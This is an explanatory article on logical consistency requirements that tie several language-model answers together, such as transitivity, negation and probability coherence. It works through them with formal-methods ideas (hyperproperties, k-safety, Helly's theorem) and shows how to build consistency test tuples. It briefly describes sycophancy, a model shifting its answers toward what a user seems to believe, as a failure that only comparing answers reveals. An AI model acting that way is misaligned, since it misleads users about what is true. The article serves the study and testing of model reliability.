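# Logical consistency requirements that tie three or more answers of a language model together

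## Why some requirements cannot be checked one answer at a time

Testers mostly grade a language model's answers one by one, as right or wrong, harmless or harmful. Logical consistency requirements instead apply to how a model's answers to several related questions fit together. For example, transitivity requires a model that ranks A above B and B above C to also rank A above C. Testers can find violations of such requirements only by comparing answers, and for transitivity they need at least three.

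A small example comes from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people or groups. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) which person should be sacrificed in every possible pair of 50 people from these dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B, a model from OpenAI, usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman. But it chose the old woman over the athlete.

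None of these choices is plainly a mistake on its own, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers. Any two of the choices are also compatible. The first and second fit the order athlete, executive, old woman. The second and third fit executive, old woman, athlete, and the first and third fit old woman, athlete, executive. No order fits all three. Three items form a *cyclic triple* when the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) also found such triples in routine work, when GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo acted as LLM judges, which are language models that compare or grade other outputs.

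### Executions, hyperproperties and the number k

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, has a vocabulary for this situation. An *execution* is one run of a system. For a language model it is one prompt together with the model's answer to it, so the same prompt asked twice makes two executions. (Formal texts say "trace".)

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens in any execution, where an observer can detect the bad event in finite time and nothing that happens later can undo it. For example, "never output a password" is a safety property. A single answer containing a password violates it, so a tester can check the answers one at a time.

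A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the set of a system's executions taken together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a service whose mean response time over all executions must stay below one second. Whether a three-second response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. In the paper's notation, a system is a set of executions, T. An ordinary property P is the set of permitted executions, and a system satisfies it if all its executions are in P, written T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted systems, and a system satisfies it if T ∈ H.

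In the response-time example, no finite set of observations can refute the requirement, because enough fast responses later could still bring the mean down. A *k-safety property* is a hyperproperty for which at most k executions are enough to show any violation, and no further executions can undo it. For example, if three answers form a cycle, they still form a cycle whatever the model answers later.

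Many requirements on language models fit one general form:

$$\forall x_1,\dots,x_k:\quad R(x_1,\dots,x_k)\;\Rightarrow\;S(y_1,\dots,y_k)$$

Here the x's are questions and the y's are the model's answers. The formula means that whenever relation R holds among questions x₁ to x_k, relation S holds among the answers. For transitivity, R is the condition that the first question compares A with B, the second B with C, and the third A with C. S is the condition that if the first answer is A and the second is B, the third is A. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use the same form with other letters. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, score the implication 0 if it holds and −1 if it fails, then average that score over answers drawn from the model.

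A tester can make sure that R holds before the model answers anything, because R concerns only the questions. The tester can then check S from the model's answers alone, without an answer key.

The number k is the smallest number of answers that is always enough to show a violation. Familiar requirements differ in it:

| k | Requirement | What shows a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never output a password | One answer that contains a password |
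| 2 | A higher income never turns a granted loan into a refusal | A granted application, and the same application with a higher income, refused |
| 3 | Transitivity | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| 4 | Associativity | Two ways of grouping the same three items, two runs each, with different results |

The loan example comes from *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022), which contrasts it with the rule that a person with no income should get no loan. That rule also concerns income, but a single decision can break it, so its k is 1.

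Associativity is the rule that f(a, f(b, c)) equals f(f(a, b), c). For example, if a model merges notes two at a time, the content of the final text should not depend on which pair it merged first. In *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally*, D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer (2022) count four runs in this rule: b with c, a with that result, a with b, and that result with c. Other properties need more runs. Christakis and colleagues require that a simulated moon lander not make fewer successful landings when it starts from an easier position, a property that needs 20 runs, ten from the original position and ten from the easier one.

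The consistency requirement for negation involves only two answers. If a model answers yes to "Is the ground wet?", it should answer no to "Is the ground not wet?", and those two answers are enough to reveal a failure. Larger requirements build on this base case. For example, a model that accepts a premise and an implication must also accept the conclusion, which ties three answers together. A tester who applies this rule treats a "no" to the conclusion as a rejection of it. If the model also answers no to the conclusion's negation, the tester cannot safely interpret the first "no" that way, and the three-answer test becomes unreliable. Comparisons also have a two-answer base case, in which the choice between A and B should stay the same when the prompt lists B first.

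### Where the concept comes from

Security researchers studied such requirements long before they had a general name. In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer described noninterference, the requirement that users with a low clearance observe exactly what they would have observed if users with a high clearance had done nothing. A leak cannot be detected from one run, because that run has to be compared with a second one that omits the high-clearance users' actions. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists noninterference among the early cases, along with robustness, the engineering guarantee that a disturbance will not push a system far from its expected behavior.

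Terauchi and Aiken later described 2-safety properties, whose violation can be shown with two finite runs. Clarkson and Schneider coined "hyperproperty" in 2008 and defined k-safety for any number k of runs. They proved that a k-safety property of one system amounts to an ordinary safety property of k copies of that system running side by side. Existing methods for proving properties of single runs could therefore be used for requirements on several runs.

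Early logics of this kind mostly handled only two runs. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) names transitivity and associativity as examples of properties for which a larger number of runs, k, is useful. *Cartesian Hoare Logic for Verifying k-Safety Properties* (Sousa and Dillig, 2016) had already introduced a logic for any k and a tool that applies it to Java programs. Sousa and Dillig mainly targeted comparators, the short routines that a sorting program uses to determine which of two items ranks higher. Every comparator must obey three rules, one of which is transitivity.

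One example, taken from a programmers' forum, is a comparator that ranks poker hands. It places three nines above a full house with three fives, and that full house above three threes, yet it treats three nines and three threes as equal. Programs that use it crash or lose items from their collections. A language model that judges outputs in pairs does the same job as a comparator, but it has no source code that a program-analysis tool could check.

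Christakis and colleagues applied k-safety to machine learning with Nomos, a specification language in which a user states the relation among inputs and the relation expected among outputs. A program then generates inputs and searches for violations. It found violations in 33 of the 52 combinations of model and property the team tried.

Pres and colleagues make the broadest argument about language models. They argue that standard training and evaluation miss a whole class of failures because they treat each input separately. They start with sycophancy, the tendency to shift answers toward whatever the user seems to believe. Each reply may read well by itself, so the dependence on the user's opinion appears only when someone compares replies to the same question from users with different opinions.

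### Consistency and accuracy

Here, *consistency* means that a model's answers agree with each other under the stated relation, and *accuracy* means that they agree with the facts. A model can be high in one and low in the other.

Answers can be consistent with each other and still be false. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its study of language models that rank emergency patients and homeless households by urgency, two cases at a time. A program that shuffles the list of patients at random and then answers every comparison according to the shuffled list will never produce a cyclic triple, but its ranking is worthless. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that counting cycles cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

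Real models make such errors too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues on self-consistent errors, where a model repeatedly returns the same wrong answer. Methods that use disagreement to detect mistakes did worse than chance on these errors. Pres and colleagues want to combine consistency training with an ordinary objective based on correct answers or external rewards, because consistency alone has trivial solutions, such as giving one fixed reply to every rewording of a question.

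Answers can also be mostly true but inconsistent. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four logical rewordings. A model that says yes to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" should also say yes when the question negates the claim twice. In April 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families.

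The second figure mixes the two notions, since a family with five wrong answers that agree would also count as a failure. The gap between the figures avoids this problem because it covers only the 135 families (38.6%) in which the model got the base question right and at least one rewording wrong, so its answers could not all be true together. Yet the rates that Gu and Chen report for each type of rewording imply that at least nine in ten of the 1,750 answers were correct, so a small share of wrong answers, spread across many families, can make a large share of the families inconsistent.

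### Answers that nobody can check

Consistency checks matter most when there is no answer key, because the answer lies in the future, is beyond what human experts can judge, or depends on something nobody observed. When a key exists, grading against it is the more direct test.

Fluri and colleagues use a forecast as an example. Suppose a model, asked in 2023, gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. No team can win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and a reader could have known this three years before the first match. But the reader can't tell from the contradiction alone whether the chance of winning is too high, the chance of surviving is too low, or both.

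They also found contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, which scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. The engine's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%). A beginner can recognize these contradictions, even though few people could say what the right scores were.

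This reasoning assumes that the true answers obey the relation. They do for chess positions and football results. The assumption is doubtful for moral choices, because there may be no true ranking of whom a car should hit, and a cycle then need not contain a false answer. Whether consistent answers are also evidence of truth is a separate and harder question.

Chawla and colleagues propose a different explanation for such cycles, from voting theory. Suppose three voters have the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each voter is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model trained on text by millions of authors with incompatible values might mix several coherent orderings in the same way. In their statistical model, the choices of GPT-OSS 20B on the Moral Machine behave like a mixture of about four orderings. On that account, each of its three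 answers about the athlete, the executive and the old woman may come from a defensible view, and it would be a mistake to read all three as coming from the same view.

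## Writing the requirement and finding how many answers it needs

A requirement in the general form R ⇒ S, where R relates the questions and S relates the answers, covers a fixed number of runs of the model. Transitivity, for example, is written with three runs, one for each comparison.

Three answers are always enough to show any violation of a requirement written with three runs, because a violation consists of three runs that meet the condition on the inputs but break the condition on the outputs. Fewer answers may be enough. For example, if ten rewordings of a yes-or-no question must all get the same answer, the formula has ten runs, but one "yes" and one "no" are enough to show any violation. The number of runs in the formula is therefore an upper limit on k.

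### Minimal violating sets

*Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) describes violations through *bad prefixes*. For a language model that has finished answering, a bad prefix is a finite set of answers that breaks the requirement no matter what else the model answers. A *minimal violating set* is a bad prefix in which every answer is needed for the violation. If any answer is removed, a model that satisfies the requirement could have given the rest.

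Finkbeiner and colleagues also prove that any k-safety property can be rewritten with more runs by listing one run several times. Every 2-safety property is therefore also a 3-safety property, so only the smallest k is informative.

Finding the smallest k takes two steps:

1. Exhibit a minimal violating set of k answers. This proves that fewer than k answers are not always enough, because a model might give exactly these answers.
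2. Show that every violation contains a violating set of at most k answers. This proves that k answers always suffice.

Together, these steps imply that k is the size of the largest minimal violating set (own derivation), so finding a small violating set isn't enough to determine k. For example, "no" to P and "yes" to "P and Q" are two answers that contradict each other. But the same questions also allow a contradiction that requires three answers, as shown below, so k is 3.

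For yes-or-no claims, the same number appears in judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine individual verdicts. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) call a list of claims together with their negations an agenda. An agenda has the *k-median property* if every inconsistent subset of it contains an inconsistent subset of at most k claims. If a "no" to a claim counts as accepting its negation, the smallest such k is the number of answers a tester needs.

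Endriss and colleagues prove that checking this property is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. So there is probably no fast method that finds k for every long list of complicated claims. The requirements below are small enough to work out by hand.

### Yes-or-no claims

The values of k in these cases are own derivations.

**A claim and its negation (k = 2).** In the wet ground example, either "yes" could be true on its own, so one answer cannot violate the requirement. There are only two questions, so no violation needs more than two answers.

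**Three options, all denied (k = 3).** A football match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win. Suppose a model says no to all three. Any two of these answers are consistent, because the remaining result is still possible, but all three together rule out every result. Two "yes" answers would also contradict each other, but that doesn't lower k. With m options, a model can deny all m, and k is m.

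**Implication (k = 2 or 3).** Suppose a bus takes a detour whenever a certain bridge is closed. If the tester knows this, they can detect a violation from two answers, "yes" to "Is the bridge closed?" and "no" to "Is the bus taking the detour?".

If the tester doesn't know it, those two answers are harmless, because the bus might keep to its route. The tester then also has to ask the model, "If the bridge is closed, does the bus take the detour?". A "yes" to this question completes the violation. Logicians call the underlying rule *modus ponens*: from P and "if P, then Q", conclude Q. Any two of the three answers are compatible:

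- If the bridge is closed and the conditional is true, the bus takes the detour.
- If the bridge is closed and the bus doesn't take the detour, the conditional is false.
- If the conditional is true and the bus doesn't take the detour, the bridge is open.

So k is 3 when the model supplies the implication and 2 when the tester does. The difference grows with longer chains. If the model accepts a claim and ten implications that lead step by step to a conclusion, but denies the conclusion, the violation takes 12 answers to show, or only two if the tester already knows the ten implications.

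In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so answering "no" to the conditional is inconsistent with answering "no" to P. In ordinary speech, though, someone can reject "if the bridge is closed, the bus takes the detour" while believing that the bridge is open. A tester should count that pair of answers as a violation only if the question makes the formal meaning clear.

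**Conjunction (k = 3).** In a legal example from Endriss and colleagues, a defendant is guilty if there was a binding contract and the defendant broke it. Answering yes to the contract, yes to the breach and no to guilt is inconsistent, but any two of these answers are compatible.

In their example, the inconsistent answers come from a vote among three judges, each of whom is consistent:

| | Contract? | Breach? | Guilty? |
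|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Consistent judges can produce an inconsistent majority when k is 3 or more, but not when k is 2. If two claims contradict each other and a majority accepts each one, the two majorities overlap, so at least one judge accepted both claims and was inconsistent.

Requiring a larger majority prevents this. A group of consistent judges stays consistent if it accepts a claim only when more than a share 1 − 1/k of them do. This follows from a result by Dietrich and List, reported by Endriss and colleagues. For k = 3 the share is two thirds. Suppose the group accepted k clashing claims. Each claim was rejected by fewer than 1/k of the judges, so the rejections together can't cover all the judges. At least one judge therefore accepted all k claims, which contradicts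 the assumption that every judge is consistent. The same risk of inconsistency arises when a tester collects several full sets of answers from a model and keeps the most common answer to each question.

### Probabilities and the ten forecasting rules

A requirement on the same questions can need more answers when a model states probabilities instead of saying yes or no. An example is the four questions P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q", where "or" includes the case in which both are true.

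With yes-or-no answers, k is 3. The answers to P and Q determine the correct answers to the other two questions, so any violation appears in the answers to P, Q and one of the other two.

With probabilities, k is 4. The probabilities of P and Q do not determine the probability of "P and Q", because the two events may tend to occur together or apart. They determine only a sum. Writing f(P) for the probability that the model states for P, the rule is

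$$f(P)+f(Q)=f(P\text{ and }Q)+f(P\text{ or }Q).$$

The probabilities of P and Q must have the same sum as the probabilities of "P and Q" and "P or Q", because both sums count a case twice if P and Q both happen and once if only one does. Suppose a model states 50% for P, 50% for Q, 10% for "P and Q" and 70% for "P or Q". The first sum is 100% and the second is 80%, so the four answers are inconsistent. Any three of them are consistent, because a different fourth answer would make the sums equal. That answer would be 90% if "P or Q" is left out, and 30% if any of the others is.

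The chain rule for conditional probabilities also needs four answers when it covers three events. The probability that P, Q and R all happen equals the probability of P, times that of Q given P, times that of R given P and Q. If a model answers 50% for each of the three factors, it must answer 12.5% for all three events happening, so an answer of 20% violates the rule. If any one of the 50% answers were missing, the rest would be consistent with the rule, because the missing answer could be 80%, which would make the product 20%.

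*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests models with ten such rules, including these two. The table sorts the rules by k. I derived the values of k and the examples myself. Each example lists its probabilities in the same order as the questions, and removing any one probability leaves the others consistent.

| k | Rule | Questions | Requirement on the stated probabilities | Example of a violation |
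|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Negation | P; not P | f(P) + f(not P) = 1 | 60%, 60% |
| 2 | Paraphrase | P; Q, which means the same | f(P) = f(Q) | 70%, 40% |
| 2 | Consequence | P; Q, which follows from P | f(P) ≤ f(Q) | 60%, 40% |
| 3 | And | P; Q; P and Q | f(P and Q) is at least f(P) + f(Q) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of f(P) and f(Q) | 80%, 80%, 40% |
| 3 | Or | P; Q; P or Q | f(P or Q) is at least the larger of f(P) and f(Q), and at most f(P) + f(Q) and at most 1 | 20%, 20%, 60% |
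| 3 | But | P; Q but not P; P or Q | f(P or Q) = f(P) + f(Q but not P) | 30%, 30%, 80% |
| 3 | Conditional | P; Q given P; P and Q | f(P) × f(Q given P) = f(P and Q) | 50%, 50%, 40% |
| 4 | And-or | P; Q; P and Q; P or Q | f(P) + f(Q) = f(P and Q) + f(P or Q) | 50%, 50%, 10%, 70% |
| 4 | Chained conditional | P; Q given P; R given P and Q; all three | f(P) × f(Q given P) × f(R given P and Q) = f(all three) | 50%, 50%, 50%, 20% |
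| 4 | Expected evidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given not Q | f(P) = f(P given Q) × f(Q) + f(P given not Q) × (1 − f(Q)) | 50%, 50%, 80%, 40% |

Seven of the ten rules need more than two answers. In every row, k equals the number of questions. The example shows that fewer answers are not always enough, and a rule about three or four questions can't need more answers than it has questions.

Some violations show up before all the answers are collected. A model that gives 30% for P and 40% for "P and Q" has already broken the "and" rule. The expected evidence rule requires the probability of P to lie between its probability given Q and its probability given not Q. A model that gives 90% for P, 80% for P given Q and 40% for P given not Q has broken this rule, whatever probability it gives Q.

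The equations are exact, but a model's forecasts vary slightly from run to run, so Paleka and colleagues ignore small deviations. For example, their statistical test accepts 50% for a claim and 59% for its negation. The deviations in all ten of the table's examples are large enough to fail that test, so this tolerance doesn't change k.

### From long cycles to cyclic triples

A test of comparisons usually covers more than three items, so a model's answers can form a longer cycle. Suppose the model ranks A above B, B above C, C above D and D above A. No three of these answers form a cyclic triple, but asking the model to compare A with C will reveal one. If it ranks C above A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triple. If it ranks A above C, then A, C and D do.

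The same step gives a general proof, which is standard in graph theory. Suppose a model has compared every pair of items and picked a winner each time, and its answers contain a cycle. Take the shortest cycle:

$$x_1 \text{ beats } x_2,\quad x_2 \text{ beats } x_3,\quad \dots,\quad x_n \text{ beats } x_1.$$

Suppose n is greater than 3. The model has also compared x₁ with x₃, so there are two cases:

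- If x₃ won, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a cycle of three.
- If x₁ won, leaving out x₂ gives a cycle of n − 1 items.

In both cases there is a shorter cycle, which contradicts the choice of the shortest one, so the shortest cycle has three items. If there is no cycle, the answers fit a ranking. Therefore, whenever no ranking fits, three of the answers are enough to show it. The example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman shows that two are not always enough, so k is 3.

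The result also holds if the model may declare ties (own derivation). One of the rules that Sousa and Dillig list for comparators is that two tied items must compare in the same way with every third item. Under this rule, a cycle of wins and ties is a violation if it contains at least one win. Suppose that in such a cycle x₁ beats x₂, and x₂ beats or ties with x₃. If x₃ beats or ties with x₁, those three answers are a violation. Otherwise x₁ beats x₃, and leaving out x₂ gives a shorter cycle that still contains a win.

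The proof needs the comparison between x₁ and x₃, and a tester may not have it. A set of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so testers often ask about only some. Suppose a tester arranges 12 items in a ring and asks the model to compare only neighbors. If each item beats the next, the 12 answers form a cycle. But any 11 of them fit a ranking, because removing one answer turns the ring into a chain. A tester who counted only cyclic triples would find no violation here. The same construction works for any number of items, so when pairs are missing, the shortest cycle in the collected answers can have any length.

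If the model would also pick a winner in every missing comparison, its full set of answers contains a cyclic triple, which the tester can find with at most four extra questions (own derivation). The first compares item 1 with item 7, which leaves a cycle of seven items whichever wins. Each later question compares two items that split the remaining cycle as evenly as possible, until a cycle of three is left.

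### Requirements with no fixed k

A tester might require that all the claims a model accepts can be true together. This is called joint satisfiability, and no fixed number of answers is always enough to test it.

A lottery shows why (own derivation). Suppose there are n tickets, and a model answers yes to "Will ticket 1 lose?", "Will ticket 2 lose?" and so on up to ticket n. It also answers yes to "Will some ticket win?". These n + 1 answers can't all be true. But any n of them can:

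- If the answer about ticket 5 is missing, ticket 5 could be the winner. The same goes for any other ticket.
- If the answer to "Will some ticket win?" is missing, all the tickets could lose.

The n + 1 answers are therefore a minimal violating set. With 100 tickets, a tester could check every group of up to 100 of the 101 answers and find nothing wrong. A lottery with k tickets produces a violation that needs k + 1 answers, so joint satisfiability is not a k-safety property for any k.

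Each violation is still finite, and no later answer can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a security policy with the same structure. A system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who has all of them can reconstruct the secret. For a fixed k, "never output all k shares" is a k-safety property. If the policy covers secrets with any number of shares, no fixed k is enough, although every leak consists of finitely many outputs.

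Other requirements can't be refuted by any finite number of answers. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, discuss requirements that a certain run exist. Their example is generalized noninterference, a security rule that requires, for any two runs, a third with the public inputs and outputs of one and the secret inputs of the other. If an observer hasn't seen the third run, it may still appear later. Similarly, a tester can't refute "for every question, there is some wording that makes the model admit uncertainty" by trying a thousand wordings, because the next one might work.

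Limiting the subject matter restores a fixed k for joint satisfiability. Suppose the claims concern a situation with only m possible outcomes. If the model's yes-or-no answers are inconsistent, every outcome makes at least one of them false. Picking one such answer for each outcome gives at most m answers that can't all be true (own derivation). For example, if at most one ticket can win a 100-ticket lottery, there are 101 possible outcomes, one for each ticket that could win and one in which no ticket wins. The bound is then 101, the number of answers in the violation above.

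People disagree about whether it is reasonable to require someone who is very confident, but not certain, of each claim to accept all of them together. Stating probabilities avoids the clash. If exactly one of the 100 tickets wins and each has the same chance, a model can consistently give each ticket a 99% chance of losing and still be certain that one will win.

### A bound for probabilities

Stated probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. The limit of m answers also holds for them, but the proof is different, because a probability such as 30% doesn't rule out any outcome. This proof uses a theorem from geometry about *convex* sets, which are sets that contain the whole line segment between any two of their points.

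Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015) state in *Helly's Theorem* that if every d + 1 or fewer sets in a finite family of convex sets in d-dimensional space have a point in common, then the whole family has a point in common. The equivalent form that matters here is that if the whole family has no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of the sets have none. *How many settings can a tight Bell inequality require?* (2026), a paper on quantum physics, uses this form.

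To apply the theorem, we first list the finest outcomes, which are the possible outcomes described in enough detail to settle every question. Two unrelated claims P and Q have four: both true, only P true, only Q true, and neither true. If there are m outcomes, a probability distribution assigns a number to each, and the numbers add up to 1. Since the first m − 1 numbers determine the last one, the distributions form a shape with m − 1 dimensions.

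Each stated probability limits which distributions are possible. If a model gives P a 30% chance, only the set of distributions that give P 30% remains. This set is convex, because any weighted average of two distributions that give P 30% also gives P 30%. The model's probabilities are incoherent exactly when the sets for all its stated probabilities have no distribution in common. In that case, by Helly's theorem with d = m − 1, some group of at most m of these sets also has no distribution in common. So every incoherent set of stated probabilities contains an incoherent subset of at most m probabilities (own derivation).

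The football match has three outcomes, so the possible distributions form a triangle in a plane. Suppose a model gives a home win 50%, a draw 30% and an away win 30%. The distributions that match each number form a line segment across the triangle. Any two of these segments cross, but the three never meet at one point, because the numbers add up to 110%. Since m is 3, three answers are always enough to show an inconsistency about this match, even if the tester asks dozens of questions such as "Will the home team avoid defeat?".

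The 2026 paper's short proof of Helly's theorem starts with n sets that have no common point, but would have one if any single set were left out. Each set can therefore be matched with a point that lies in all the others. If n is greater than d + 1, these points can be split into two groups so that a weighted average of one group equals a weighted average of the other. For example, with four points in a plane, either one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or two of the lines between them cross.

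Let z be the shared average. Each set contains all the chosen points except possibly one, and that one point belongs to only one of the two groups. All the points in the other group lie in the set, so their average z does too. Therefore z lies in every set. But the sets were supposed to have no common point, so n can't be greater than d + 1.

The bound also covers conditional probabilities. If a model assigns Q a 40% probability given P, then the probability of "P and Q" must be 40% of the probability of P. If P has probability zero, any conditional probability meets this condition. Weighted averages preserve the relation. The chained conditional rule has four finest outcomes: P fails; P happens but Q fails; P and Q happen but R fails; or all three happen. The bound is therefore 4, and the example with 50%, 50%, 50% and 20% needs all four answers.

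In general, no smaller bound is possible. Suppose a model gives each of m outcomes a probability of 0.9/m, so that the total is 90% instead of 100%. The m probabilities are incoherent together, but any m − 1 of them are coherent, because the missing outcome could have the remaining probability.

The bound is most useful when many questions concern a few outcomes. It adds nothing for unrelated claims. Ten unrelated claims allow 1,024 combinations of true and false, so Helly's theorem only guarantees an incoherent subset of at most 1,024 answers, but the tester asked only ten questions.

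## Building the query tuples and asking the questions

A *query tuple* is a group of questions with a known logical relation, whose answers the tester checks together. The *violation rate* is the share of tested tuples whose answers break the requirement. This rate means little if the questions don't have the relation the tester assumes, so the tester needs a reliable source for that relation.

### Where the relation comes from

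Any three items can be used to test transitivity. Claims must be chosen more carefully, and the safest source for them is a *partition*, a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen. An election with candidates X, Y and Z has four outcomes: X wins, Y wins, Z wins, or nobody wins, for example because a court annuls the vote. Every claim about the winner corresponds to a set of these outcomes. One claim implies another if its set lies inside the other's, and two claims are negations of each other if every outcome belongs to exactly one of their sets. A program can therefore generate correct tuples from the list.

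A tester without the list can easily write a bad negation. Suppose the tester forgets about Z and treats "Will Y win?" as the negation of "Will X win?". A model gives X 45% and Y 35%. The total is 80%, and the negation rule requires 100%, so the tester records a violation, but the model may have given Z the other 20%. With yes-or-no questions, two "no" answers cause the same false alarm. If the total were more than 100%, the contradiction would be real, because X and Y can't both win. Fluri and colleagues used a correct pair when they asked whether women will hold more than half of the US Senate's seats in 2035 and whether they will hold half or fewer.

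Another source is a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links, such as one from "golden retriever" to "dog" and one from "dog" to "mammal". Together, these two links imply that a golden retriever is a mammal. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests models on this example, on negations, and on claims that exclude each other. A graph covers many subjects with little effort, but any wrong link produces wrong tuples. A missing link is also ambiguous, because the claim may be false or the database may just lack it.

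A language model can also write the tuples, which suits subjects that no database covers. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o combine forecasting questions. It first rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the team kept the top 200 for each rule. This removed questions such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows. The team then used another language model call to reject tuples with faulty logic.

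The instructions for these calls list typical mistakes. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a question about which of the two will happen, so the writer should ask whether either of them will. Another example is that if at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, it doesn't follow that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents, because that depends on how many people the world has by then.

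A model that checks tuples can miss the same errors as the model that wrote them, so people should read at least a sample. Gu and Chen reviewed all 350 of their base questions by hand before adding rewordings, and then inspected those too.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to determine (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). The tester takes an input, transforms it into a second one, runs the program on both and checks a relation between the outputs. For example, a program that squares numbers should return the same result for 7 and −7. These relations have the general form R ⇒ S and involve at least two inputs.

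In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations, including transitivity, from 44 papers. They ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and found violations in 18% of the tests.

*LLMORPH* (2026) examined more than 900 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real errors by the model. If that share held for all the violations, the rate would fall from 18% to about 11%. Most of the false alarms came from faulty transformations. One, meant to add a harmless misspelling, turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile". Replacing a word with a synonym can also change the meaning, since a "superb" film may be better than a "great" one. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so an estimate for one relation can't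 be used to correct the rate for another.

### A specification in the style of Nomos

The specification language Nomos, which Christakis and colleagues published in 2022, automates metamorphic testing. They used it on small classifiers and a game-playing program, but its format also suits language models. A specification contains `requires` clauses for the condition on the inputs (R), Python code that runs the model, and `ensures` clauses for the condition on the outputs (S). Transitivity could look like this (own example):

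```
input a;
input b;
input c;
requires !(a == b);
requires !(b == c);
requires !(a == c);
output ab;
output bc;
output ac;
{
  ab = prefer(a, b)
  bc = prefer(b, c)
  ac = prefer(a, c)
}
# 1 = first item wins, 0 = second item wins
ensures (ab == 1 && bc == 1) ==> ac == 1;
ensures (ab == 0 && bc == 0) ==> ac == 0;
```

The tester supplies the function `prefer`, which sends a comparison to the model and converts the reply to 1 or 0. There are two `ensures` clauses because a cycle can run in either direction. The first clause detects A over B, B over C and C over A, and the second detects B over A, C over B and A over C. Each of the other six possible answer patterns fits a ranking.

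Nomos turns a specification into a *test harness*, a program that draws random inputs, discards those that fail a `requires` clause, runs the model on the rest and records every broken `ensures` clause. Christakis and colleagues ran 5,000 tests per harness, and repeated each harness with ten random seeds. They wrote 30 properties and found violations of 24:

| Task | Model | Properties specified | Properties violated |
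|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | Neural network | 12 | 7 |
| Predicting reoffending | Decision tree | 12 | 6 |
| Granting credit | Neural network | 10 | 6 |
| Granting credit | Decision tree | 10 | 6 |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | Neural network | 1 | 1 |
| Recognizing spoken commands | Neural network | 1 | 1 |
| Rating the tone of hotel reviews | Neural network | 4 | 4 |
| Landing a simulated moon lander | Trained policy | 2 | 2 |

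A model can pass a property without being good. Four of the six properties that passed concerned a feature that almost never affected the models' decisions. For example, the credit models nearly ignored an applicant's installment rate, so changing it could hardly produce a wrong decision.

### Separate sessions or one shared prompt

The specification above calls the model three times. A tester can make each call in a new session, so the model doesn't see its earlier answers, or put all three comparisons in one prompt.

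Separate sessions match how an LLM judge compares thousands of pairs one at a time, or how different users ask related questions. Paleka and colleagues asked their forecasting questions in separate sessions. A shared prompt matches how a single user asks for several answers at once, for example in a report. It also reduces k from 3 to 1, because the whole reply is one execution and a cycle within it is enough to show the violation (own derivation).

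A conversation lies between these cases because the model receives each new question together with the earlier exchange. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 answered some repeated questions differently depending on the conversation before them. Including earlier answers in the prompt doesn't guarantee consistency. In *CAPE* (2025), a study of personality questionnaires, models gave similar answers to "You take charge" and "You try to lead others" but struggled to give opposite answers to pairs such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say".

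Asking several questions in one prompt or adding irrelevant context can also shift a model's forecasts, and the order in which a prompt lists two items can affect which one the model chooses. A tester should keep the prompt format the same throughout a tuple, or vary it on purpose.

### When the same question gets different answers

The moon lander property needs 20 runs only because the simulator is random. The lander's engines don't fire exactly the same way each time, so one landing from each starting position would show little. The specification therefore runs the game from both positions with the same ten random seeds. In a deterministic simulator, one game from each position would be enough, and k would be 2.

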